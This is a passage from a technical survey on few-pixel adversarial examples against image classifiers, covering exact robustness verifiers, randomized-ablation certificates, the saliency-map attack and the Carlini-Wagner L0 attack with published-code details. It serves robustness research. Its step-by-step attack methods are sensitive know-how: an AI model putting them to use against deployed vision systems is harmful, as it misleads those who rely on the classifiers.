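Sorting can fail once a network has hidden units. Consider five inputs that all start at 0, and the margin

1 − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1) − 0.4 · (c + d + e)

The middle term is a single ReLU unit. Raising only *a* or only *b* to 1 leaves it at max(0, 0) = 0. Raising both lowers the margin from 1 to −1, so the minimum distance is 2.

An attack that picks the most helpful input at each step never finds this pair. At the start, changing *a* or *b* alone has no effect, while changing *c*, *d* or *e* lowers the margin by 0.4. The attack changes *c*, *d* and *e* and succeeds with a margin of −0.2. Undoing any one of these changes brings the margin back above 0, so the set is minimal, but it isn't minimum because the pair is smaller. The input gradient doesn't help find the pair either, since the derivatives for *a* and *b* are both 0 at the original input.

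Working backwards solves this case. An attack that starts with all five inputs at 1, and repeatedly restores the one whose loss matters least, restores *c*, *d* and *e* and keeps *a* and *b*. But it fails on other functions. Take three inputs that start at 0 and the margin

1 − max(1.5a, 2(b + c − 1))

Changing *a* alone lowers this margin to −0.5, so the minimum distance is 1. When all three inputs are at 1, the margin is −1. Restoring *a* leaves it at −1, while restoring *b* or *c* raises it to −0.5. The backward search therefore restores *a* first and then stops with *b* and *c* still changed, because the misclassification now depends on both changes.

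Testing every pair of inputs would have solved the first example, but that search would also fail on a unit that responds only when three inputs change together.

### Proving that no small change works

To certify a network against changes to k pixels, a verifier must account for every set of k pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. In 2023 Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen released Calzone, an exact verifier that avoids checking these sets one by one.

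If a network is safe when twenty given pixels take any values, it is also safe when any five of those twenty do. The verifier Calzone uses this fact, so one check of a large set can verify thousands of small ones. It needs a covering design, which is a collection of large sets chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them.

For example, seven pixels contain 21 pairs. The seven triples 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 cover all of them, so seven successful checks can replace 21.

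For each large set, Calzone runs a fast verifier that replaces every ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it. This gives a linear function that the true margin never falls below. If the smallest value of this function is above 0, the whole set is safe. Otherwise, the network may be vulnerable or the lines may be too loose, so Calzone covers the set with smaller sets and tries again.

When a failed set has only k pixels, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. This slower method treats each ReLU unit exactly, as either on or off, so it either proves the set safe or finds an adversarial example. To choose the set sizes, Calzone first tests random samples, estimates how often sets of each size pass and how long they take, and calculates the fastest sequence.

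Its developers tested it on small image classifiers with budgets of up to five pixels. It usually finished an image within a few minutes, but took up to a few hours on the hardest five-pixel cases. The exact solver alone was already too slow at three pixels.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report Calzone's one-pixel results for eight networks, using the first 100 test images for each. Subtracting the number of safe images from the number correctly classified gives the number whose minimum distance is exactly 1. The last column shows how many images a single linear bound covering every possible one-pixel change could certify. "PGD" marks networks trained on adversarial examples.

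| Network | Correctly classified | No one-pixel adversarial example | Minimum distance 1 | Certified by a single bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 99 | 97 | 2 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 3 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, PGD | 94 | 93 | 1 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMed, PGD | 99 | 94 | 5 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 3 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall, PGD | 83 | 75 | 8 | 0 |
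| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed, PGD | 86 | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, PGD | 70 | 61 | 9 | 0 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. On four of the eight networks, the single bound certified none of the images, although most were safe. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a network is vulnerable, just as a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe.

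### Faster exact verifiers

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, the successor to Calzone. CoVerD uses covering sets of different sizes, but it still lets every pixel in a large set change at once, even when the budget is only five pixels.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this waste by sorting, as in the linear example. Once a verifier has a linear function that stays below the margin, it can find the function's smallest value under k changes by adding up the k largest pushes. Their small demonstration network has three inputs and a budget of two. Letting all three inputs vary gives a lower bound of −1 on the output, which doesn't settle whether the network is safe. Sorting raises the bound to 0.05, which proves that it is. Adding this step to CoVerD made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

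The strongest results so far come from *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). Its verifier can also divide the problem by fixing some of the changed pixels. With a budget of five, it may try to prove that the network is safe when pixel 17 and any four others change. If it succeeds, this covers every set of five that includes pixel 17. If it fails, the verifier fixes a second pixel and lets any three others change, and so on. It can also require at least two of the changes to fall within some larger group of pixels, and then split that group with a covering design. For each image, it samples both kinds of subproblem to estimate which approach will be faster.

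Before running the verifier, Deng and colleagues searched for adversarial examples with σ-zero, an attack by Cinà and colleagues, and excluded every image for which it found one within the budget. On eleven MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with 384 to 4,504 neurons, 740 image-network pairs remained at a budget of five pixels. With 30 minutes per pair, FocusBranch certified 641 of them, while CoVerD certified 100 without sorting and 375 with it.

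Adding up their results for the eleven networks accounts for all 1,058 correctly classified cases.

| Budget in pixels | Attack succeeded | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

With a budget of three pixels, every case has either an adversarial example or a certificate that none exists, so the attack missed no vulnerable image. In another 91 cases, the attack first succeeded with four pixels. These cases all have a certificate for three pixels, so their minimum distance is exactly four.

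In a further 109 cases, the attack first succeeded with five pixels. At most ten of these lack a certificate for four pixels, so the attack found the true minimum in at least 99. This is good evidence that a modern attack can come very close to the minimum distance on small networks. It doesn't show how close the same attack comes on large networks, or how close weaker attacks come.

The share of undecided cases grows from 1% at four pixels to 9% at five and 26% at six. More computing time would settle some of these cases, since the verifier is exact and stops only because of the 30-minute limit.

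Larger networks and colour images are harder to certify. Given an hour for each image, FocusBranch certified eight of nine remaining images at three pixels on an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network, it certified four of five. Three colour pixels contain nine channel values, which makes the linear bounds looser. Deng and colleagues did not use σ-zero to search for adversarial examples on the CIFAR-10 network, because σ-zero counts channels and their certificates count pixels.

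### Certificates from hiding most of the image

Another way to get a certificate is to build a classifier that is easier to analyse. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) classify many copies of an image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and take a vote. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of those pixels.

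If an image has ten pixels and each copy shows two of them, there are 45 possible pairs of visible pixels, and each pixel appears in 9 of them. Changing one pixel can therefore alter at most 9 of the 45 votes, or 20%. If the correct class has 75% of the votes, it keeps at least 55% and still wins. Changing two pixels can alter up to 17 votes, or 38%, which could reduce the correct class to 37%, so the guarantee covers only one change.

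In general, let the image have d pixels, of which r are visible in each copy, and let the attacker change k. There are C(d, r) ways to choose the visible pixels, where C(d, r) is the number of sets of r pixels out of d, and C(d − k, r) of these avoid every changed pixel. The largest share of votes that the attacker can alter is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

The correct class is certain to win if its share of the votes is more than 0.5 + Δ. For an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels and eight changes, Δ is about 0.38, so the correct class needs about 88% of the votes. The argument works for any base classifier, however large, because it depends only on the vote counts.

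Counting every possible copy is infeasible, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 random copies. Their certificates therefore hold with 95% confidence rather than with the certainty of an exact verifier. They train the base classifier on partly hidden images and encode hidden pixels so that the classifier can distinguish them from black ones.

Showing more pixels makes each vote more accurate, but it also lets each changed pixel affect more votes. The table gives their MNIST results for three settings. The last column, calculated from the formula, is the largest budget the method could certify even if every vote were correct. Certification requires a vote share above 0.5 + Δ, which is impossible once Δ reaches 0.5.

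| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels | 26 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |

Levine and Feizi also attacked the 45-pixel version with a black-box method on 275 images. The attack needed a median of 31 pixel changes, while the median certificate was 8. The minimum distance for a typical image could be anywhere between these two numbers. A stronger attack might lower the 31, but better training could not raise the certificate above 11 pixels at this setting, because 11 is the most that can be certified with the counting argument.

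The method also works on larger images, but it lowers accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 7 pixels with 75 visible, and accuracy was 78%, compared with 93% for an ordinary network of the same design. On ImageNet, the median was 16 pixels with 1,000 of 50,176 visible, and accuracy fell from 76% to 61%.

These certificates apply only to the voting classifier and give no lower bound for an ordinary network, even one with the same architecture. The exact verifiers do give such bounds, but the largest network in Deng and colleagues' tests is far smaller than a typical ImageNet classifier. For ordinary ImageNet networks, published attacks therefore give upper bounds on the minimum distance, but no certificates of comparable size show how far below those bounds the true minimum lies.

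## The saliency-map attack

Attacks give upper bounds on the minimum distance. Papernot and colleagues introduced one of the first attacks designed to change few pixels, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted white-box attack. In each round it picks two pixels, sets both to an extreme value and runs the network again. It never undoes a change, and it stops when the network gives the target label or when it reaches the limit on changed pixels.

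### From derivatives to a saliency score

The attack starts each round by computing the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class output with respect to every input value. For an MNIST digit, with ten classes and 784 pixels, the table has 7,840 entries. They show which class outputs rise and which fall when a given pixel gets slightly brighter.

The attack reduces the entries for each pixel to two numbers. With t as the target class and Z as the logits, these are

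aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ
bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

So aᵢ is the rate at which the target's logit rises as pixel i gets brighter, and bᵢ is the combined rate for all the other logits. The saliency score of the pixel is

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0
S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

The two sign conditions rule out any pixel that lowers the target's logit or raises the sum of the others. Among the remaining pixels, the product tends to be higher for those that have a large effect on both. A pixel with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9, while one with a = 5.9 and b = −0.1 scores only 0.59. To find pixels to darken instead, the attack reverses both conditions.

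Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so their attack scores pairs of pixels. It adds the two a values and the two b values, requires the first sum to be positive and the second negative, and picks the pair whose sums have the largest product in absolute value. This lets one pixel make up for the other's failure to meet a condition. Larger groups would allow more of this, but there are far more of them to check.

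### One round with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels and the network has three classes, the target T and two others, U and V. The logits are 1 for T, 6 for U and 2 for V, so the network classifies the image as U. Pixel 1 has a brightness of 0.2 and the other three are black. The derivatives in this example are invented.

| Pixel | T (this is a) | U | V | b = U + V | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
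| 1 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0, because b is positive |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −6 | 0, because a is negative |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

An attack that scored single pixels would choose pixel 4. The six pairs give a different answer.

| Pair | Sum of a | Sum of b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −7 | 7 |
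| 2 and 4 | 2 | −7 | 14 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | −2 | 10 |

The attack selects pixels 1 and 2 as a pair, although neither qualifies alone. Pixel 1 raises the target logit a lot but also raises the sum of the other two logits, and pixel 2 lowers that sum by more than pixel 1 raises it.

The attack now sets both pixels to 1, so pixel 1 rises by 0.8 and pixel 2 by 1. If the derivatives stayed constant, the logit of T would become 1 + 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 4. The logit of U would fall to 1.2 and that of V would rise to 2.4, so the network would classify the image as T. But the derivatives change as the pixels change, so the attack has to run the network to check the classification. If it is not T, the attack computes a new Jacobian and chooses again from pixels 3 and 4.

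### The jump to an extreme value

L0 distance counts a small change the same as a large one, so an attack can keep the number of changes low by making each one as large as possible. Papernot and colleagues tried smaller steps and found that the attack then altered more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, measured the same effect on a variant of JSMA. The variant changed an average of 14.9 MNIST pixels with full jumps and 31.5 with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the total change to any pixel, although the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Some users prefer more but smaller changes. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies JSMA with a deliberately small step to keep the alteration gradual.

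A derivative describes only a slight change, so it can mispredict the effect of the jump. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examined two ImageNet networks trained to resist attack, looking at the 0.1% of pixels whose gradients predicted the largest drop in the margin. The predicted drop averaged 0.07 to 0.08 per pixel, but changing the pixels raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA always takes the top-ranked pair and keeps it without checking that it helped, so it is exposed to this kind of error.

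### The search set and the stopping rules

The search set is the list of pixels the attack may still choose. The attack removes a pixel from the set after raising its value to 1, since the pixel can't get any brighter. In the published pseudocode, the set starts with every pixel, including those that are already white. Choosing one of those would waste half a round. The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch leaves white pixels out from the start.

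The attack stops when the network gives the target label, when the search set is empty, or when it reaches the largest allowed number of rounds. For MNIST, that number is

rounds = ⌊784 · Υ / (2 · 100)⌋

where Υ is the distortion cap, the largest percentage of pixels the attack may change, and the brackets mean rounding down. In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues set Υ to 14.5, which gives 56 rounds and a budget of 112 pixels. The library rounds up, so the same cap would give 57 rounds and 114 pixels.

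The pseudocode doesn't cover the case where no pair meets the sign conditions. Wiyatno and Xu's variant stops in that case and counts the attempt as a failure unless the label has already changed.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet network, an early design for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and tried to turn it into each of the nine others, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing 2 pixels (0.26% of the image) and the hardest 108 (13.78%).

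They then took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong labels. This made 270,000 attempts in all, each taking less than a second. They chose the cap of 14.5% after finding that a higher one barely increased the success rate. In a study of human perception, they also found that most people could still read the digits at this level.

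| Source of images | Success rate | Average pixels changed, successes only | Average pixels changed, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |

On the test set, a successful attack changed 4.03% of the 784 pixels on average, or about 32. The average over all attempts was higher, at 4.45%, partly because the 2.95% of attempts that failed usually ran until they reached the cap of 112 pixels. But even if every failure had changed 112 pixels, the overall average would be only 4.33%. To reach 4.45%, the failures would have had to change about 18% of the pixels on average, which is more than the cap allows. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

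Neither average is an average minimum distance, because the first leaves out the hardest cases and the second assigns them a number that depends on the cap. The two averages can differ widely for the version of the attack that darkens pixels. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changed an average of 3.62% of the pixels in those successes, fewer than the brightening version did. If its failures all stopped at 112 pixels, its average over all attempts would be about 7.4%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the success rate is low because darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. It may also be low because most of an MNIST image is already black and can't get darker.

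The attack's difficulty also varied widely between digits, which the averages don't show. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, and images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard.

The success rate also depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, ran JSMA with the same cap on their own LeNet and succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts on test images, with an average of 44.63 changed pixels. On a second LeNet the rate was 96.7%, close to the original result. They attribute the lower rate on the first network to its higher accuracy. But that network classified 99.49% of test images correctly, compared with 99.41% for the original one, so test accuracy alone is unlikely to explain a difference of ten percentage points.

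### Logits or probabilities

The original attack computes its derivatives from the logits. Papernot and colleagues explain that softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the scores less informative. In later work on distilled networks, the same group used the probabilities F instead. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F, and they found that both fail on distilled networks.

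The switch changes how the attack scores pairs of pixels. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes together lose, and b always equals −a. The two sign conditions become one, and the score becomes a². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest derivatives of the target's probability, which the attack can find by sorting.

The derivative of the target's probability is

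∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ = Fₜ · (∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum covers all classes, including the target. Each logit now counts in proportion to its class's current probability. In the four-pixel example, U has a probability of 97.6% and V only 1.8%. The part in brackets is about 5.9 for pixel 1, 2.9 for pixel 2, 4.9 for pixel 3 and 2.0 for pixel 4, so JSMA-F picks pixels 1 and 3.

JSMA-Z rejects that pair because changing it raises the sum of the other logits, even though the derivatives predict that the change would work, with logits of 7 for T, 2.2 for U and 6.4 for V. The attacker only needs T's logit to exceed each of the others, and their sum is a poor measure of that. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. JSMA-Z does not change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of winning. JSMA-F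 has the opposite weakness. It gives almost no weight to V, whose predicted logit rises from 2 to 6.4, close to the target's 7.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which version needs fewer changes. The table gives averages for the easiest of the nine targets on each image. The figures here are for brightening. Wiyatno and Xu use a plus sign for brightening and a minus sign for darkening in their attack names, so their "JSMA-F" is a darkening attack.

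| Dataset and source | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Wiyatno and Xu | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Wiyatno and Xu found that JSMA-F needed about a third as many changes as JSMA-Z on both datasets. Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA-F needed slightly fewer changes on MNIST but more on CIFAR-10, where the gap grew to 110 changes for JSMA-F and 58 for JSMA-Z when they chose the target at random. On MNIST, the two papers report nearly the same result for JSMA-F, but their results for JSMA-Z differ by a factor of 2.6, although both based their network designs on the same earlier paper. Differences in code or training probably explain much of that gap.

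### The cost of searching pairs

An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a computer can score them all in a fraction of a second. The attack has to repeat this search in every round, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. An Inception v3 image has 342 times as many input values as an MNIST image, and so about 117,000 times as many pairs, roughly 36 billion. (Carlini and Wagner's estimate of 2³⁶ includes each pair twice, once in each order.)

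Carlini and Wagner report that success "falls off dramatically" without the search over pairs, and they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image because they judged that the search then took too much computing time and memory. Storing one four-byte score for every ordered pair would take about 288 gigabytes, but a program can work through the pairs in blocks and keep only the best one so far. A modern graphics processor performs trillions of operations per second and should need seconds at most for each round. JSMA-F can avoid the search altogether by sorting.

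Each round of the attack needs two gradient computations, however many classes the network has, because the score uses only the target class's derivative and the sum of the other classes' derivatives. The attack therefore doesn't have to compute the full Jacobian, which grows with the number of classes.

*Adversarial-Playground* (Norton and Qi, 2017) reduced the search by requiring one pixel of each pair to be among the most promising when pixels are ranked individually. On MNIST, with a cap of 20% and the top 15% of pixels as candidates, the average time fell from 0.81 to 0.48 seconds and the success rate stayed at 86.7%. Large images remain a problem if the candidates are a fixed share of the pixels, because the number of pairs still grows with the square of the image size. For an Inception v3 input, 15% would leave more than 10 billion ordered pairs. More recent work on the attack's speed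 includes *FastJSMA* (Gao, 2025).

### The maximal variant

JSMA requires the user to choose a target class and to decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version looks for pixels that lower the score of the correct class and stops once the model gives any wrong label. In every round, their maximal version scores each pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the highest-scoring change. It also keeps a record of past changes to avoid changing a pixel back and forth.

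The maximal version, using probabilities, changed 14.9 MNIST pixels on average and succeeded on all images. This figure isn't comparable to the original attack's 32, which is an average over nine prescribed targets. JSMA-F on its easiest target is a fairer comparison. In the experiment that reports both, the maximal version needed 14.1 changes on MNIST and JSMA-F needed 17.9. The maximal version needed more changes than JSMA-F on the other two datasets, with 18.8 against 17.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 19.1 against 15.5 on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the maximal version as consistently faster than the fastest targeted attacks, but these results don't support that for JSMA-F. The maximal version's advantage is that it needs only one run, whereas finding the easiest target takes nine.

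### The weighted and Taylor variants

Combey and colleagues start from the weakness of JSMA-Z described above. Suppose the classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and then 0 for all the rest, and the second class is the target. Lowering the logits of classes with zero probability achieves nothing, but JSMA-Z gives them the same weight as the leading class. The weighted variant multiplies each competing class's derivative by its probability, replacing b with

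bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

and leaves a unchanged. The Taylor variant also multiplies every derivative by 1 − xᵢ, the distance the pixel can still rise. A pixel at 0.95 with a large derivative then ranks below a black pixel with a moderate one, since the first can move by only 0.05.

The table gives their results for targeted attacks on correctly classified test images. The attack was limited to 112 changes on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 figures count channels.

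| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

These averages probably understate the improvement because they cover only successful attacks, and the two variants also succeed on harder cases where JSMA fails. On images where JSMA did better, the variants needed fewer than 10 extra changes on average, compared with more than 17 extra for JSMA on images where it did worse.

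The weighted and Taylor variants finish in fewer rounds than JSMA, so they were about 1.3 and 1.4 times as fast when attacking MNIST images one at a time. In batches of 1,000, all three took about the same time, since a batch finishes only when its slowest image does.

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needs fewer changes than any of them but takes much longer. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Combey and colleagues found that it made 24.97 changes on average and took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples. Their own attacks took 100 seconds, about 54 times as fast. Carlini and Wagner had reported that their attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they made the JSMA code 50 times faster. Such speed ratios therefore depend as much on the implementation as on the method.

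The gap in changes was smaller in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images of traffic signs, each with 3,072 channel values.

| Untargeted attack | Success rate | Average changes | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted weighted | 95.31% | 17.63 | 760 |
| Non-targeted Taylor | 96.87% | 15.86 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 7,470 |
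| Maximal weighted | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.56 | 260,751 |

The maximal weighted version averaged within two changes of the Carlini-Wagner attack, succeeded slightly more often and took under two hours instead of three days. The non-targeted Taylor version was more than five times as fast as non-targeted JSMA. Most of that speedup must come from faster rounds, since JSMA averaged about 14 rounds per image and the Taylor version about 9, assuming failures ran to the full 56. All these variants still search over pairs, and Combey and colleagues recommend them only for small inputs.

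## The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and its comparison with the saliency-map attack

The saliency-map attack starts with an unchanged image and alters two more pixels in each round. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead starts by letting every pixel change, then removes pixels from the set it may change until altering the remaining ones can no longer fool the network. It chooses which pixels to remove by repeatedly running an attack that minimises L2 distance, which, unlike the L0 count, has a usable gradient.

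### The L2 attack inside the L0 attack

Given an image x and a target class t, the L2 attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance, and the constant c sets the weight of the second. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If the target has a logit of 1 and the other classes have 6 and 2, f is 5. With κ = 0, the setting in the main tests, f reaches its minimum when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and changing the image further doesn't lower it. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit is higher than the others by at least κ.

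JSMA-Z, the logit version of the saliency-map attack, can reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class that has no chance of being predicted. The function f avoids this weakness because it depends only on the strongest competing class.

In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 attack attempts. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks, gave an average L2 distance of 2.03, while the logit difference gave 1.11. Both succeeded in every attempt, but the same difference computed from probabilities succeeded in only 78%. Carlini and Wagner explain that cross-entropy keeps rewarding the attack after the label has changed, which drives the search towards images farther from the original.

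The attack uses the tanh substitution described earlier to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. It optimizes the substitute variable w with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each variable.

If c is too small, the image stays close to the original and its label never changes, but if c is too large, the distance has almost no effect on the search. The L0 attack therefore starts with a very low c and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. In 70% of cases in the first version's tests, the smallest c that worked gave an L2 distance within 5% of the best result for any c. In 98% of cases, it was within 30%.

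### Removing pixels

Each round first runs the L2 attack, allowing it to change only the pixels that earlier rounds have not frozen. If the L2 attack succeeds, the L0 attack computes the gradient g of f at the altered image and multiplies each pixel's derivative gᵢ by its change δᵢ. The size of this product estimates how much the pixel's change helped to lower f. The L0 attack then resets the least helpful pixel to its original value and freezes it permanently.

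The next round starts from the previous round's altered image. This warm start saves time because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last altered image that worked.

Taken literally, the paper's formula chooses the wrong pixel. It picks the one with the smallest gᵢ · δᵢ, but a change that lowers f has the opposite sign to the gradient, so the most helpful pixel has the most negative product. Carlini and Wagner explain the formula in terms of how much f falls, and the published code uses absolute values. They also tried the simpler method of ranking pixels by the size of the change alone, but it gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

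The linear classifier from the discussion of minimum distance illustrates the procedure. Its margin is 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.6, and its inputs start at (0.5, 0.25, 0.9), which gives a margin of 3. The first two rows give the smallest L2 change that reduces the margin to zero. An actual attack would need a very slightly larger change.

| Round | Changes to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
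| 1 | −0.5, +0.4, −0.2 | 2, 0.8, 0.2 | Freeze x₃ |
| 2 | −0.5, +0.5, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Freeze x₂ |
| 3 | −0.5, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | Failure, since 2 is less than 3 |

The attack returns the result of round 2, with two changes, which is the minimum distance for this input.

The attack doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of pixels, or even a set from which no pixel can be removed. It stops the first time the L2 attack fails, without testing whether it could have removed a different pixel. The L2 attack can also fail even when changing only the remaining pixels would be enough to produce an adversarial example.

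The first run of the L0 attack can change every pixel, so the attack succeeds on exactly those images where the unrestricted L2 attack succeeds, regardless of how many changed pixels remain at the end. A 100% success rate therefore does not show that changing a few pixels was enough.

### Shrinking a set and growing one

Carlini and Wagner argue that shrinking the set of changed pixels is better than growing it because the attack has more information. JSMA has to select pixels by their estimated usefulness before it has an adversarial example. The Carlini-Wagner attack already has one and identifies which changes it doesn't need. It also readjusts all the remaining pixels after each removal, whereas JSMA sets a pixel to an extreme value and leaves it there.

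The two small functions on which simple searches failed earlier show where this helps. With the margin 1 − max(1.5a, 2(b + c − 1)) and all inputs at 0, a backward search from fully changed inputs kept *b* and *c*, although changing *a* alone was enough. The L2 attack starts from the original input, where only *a* has a non-zero derivative, so it changes only *a* and finds the minimum number of changes.

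The other margin was 1 − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1) − 0.4 · (c + d + e), where changing *a* and *b* together is enough but changing only one of them has no effect. Their derivatives are zero at the start, so the L2 attack raises *c*, *d* and *e* to about 0.83 each and doesn't change *a* or *b*. Freezing any one of the three makes the L2 attack fail, so the L0 attack returns three changes, although changing *a* and *b* would be enough. Shrinking can't recover a pixel that the L2 attack never used. Carlini and Wagner's standalone L2 attack also tries several random starting points, which lowered L2 distances by 12% on average. Starting with *a* + *b* above 1 could let the attack find the pair.

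### The published code

Carlini's (2016) program for the attack, *l0_attack.py*, differs from the paper in several ways. It starts with c at 0.001, allows 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each value of c, and stops if c reaches 2 million. By default it never lowers c between rounds. It also ends each L2 run at the first image that works, with the target's logit ahead by about 0.01, instead of taking further steps to reduce the L2 distance.

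The paper describes freezing one pixel per round, while the code can freeze several. The code goes through the pixels from the lowest score upwards and stops once the number it has frozen in that round reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. It can therefore freeze nine pixels in one round if all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have changed, but only one if 11 or fewer have changed. The round also ends as soon as the code freezes a pixel with a score above 0.01.

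This second rule can make the attack very slow. Hyperion, a speech-processing library with its own version of the attack, replaces the 0.01 limit with half the largest score. Its developers note in a comment that with the original limit, the attack removes one value at a time, which they found infeasible for speech.

Freezing several pixels at once is faster but can leave a few more pixels changed than necessary. With 40 changed pixels, the code freezes two per round. If the next L2 run fails, the code returns the previous image, even if freezing only one of the two would have worked.

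When the code counts changed pixels, it ignores any pixel whose channels have all changed by less than 0.0001. Some tolerance is necessary because the tanh substitution makes a black pixel about 0.00000025 too bright if the attack is still allowed to change it, even when the attack hasn't done so. Rounding to the 256 levels of an image file would erase all the changes the code ignores and some that it counts.

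For colour images, the code scores whole pixels. It adds up a pixel's three signed channel changes, takes the absolute value of the sum, and multiplies this by the total size of the three derivatives. Opposite changes can therefore cancel. If red rises by 0.4, green falls by 0.4 and blue stays the same, the pixel scores zero, and the code freezes it among the first, however much the attack depends on it. The absolute changes would add up to 0.8. This cancellation can only make the attack worse at choosing pixels, and it doesn't affect greyscale images.

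A setting called *independent_channels* makes the code freeze channel values one at a time. It is off by default, and a comment marks it "not recommended".

The largest departure concerns the gradient. The paper uses the gradient of f, but the code uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the L2 distance, with respect to w. The code computes it at an image that already fools the network, where f has normally reached its floor and its gradient is zero. Only the distance term is left. For a greyscale pixel with new brightness p and change δ, the score is then

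4p(1 − p) · δ²

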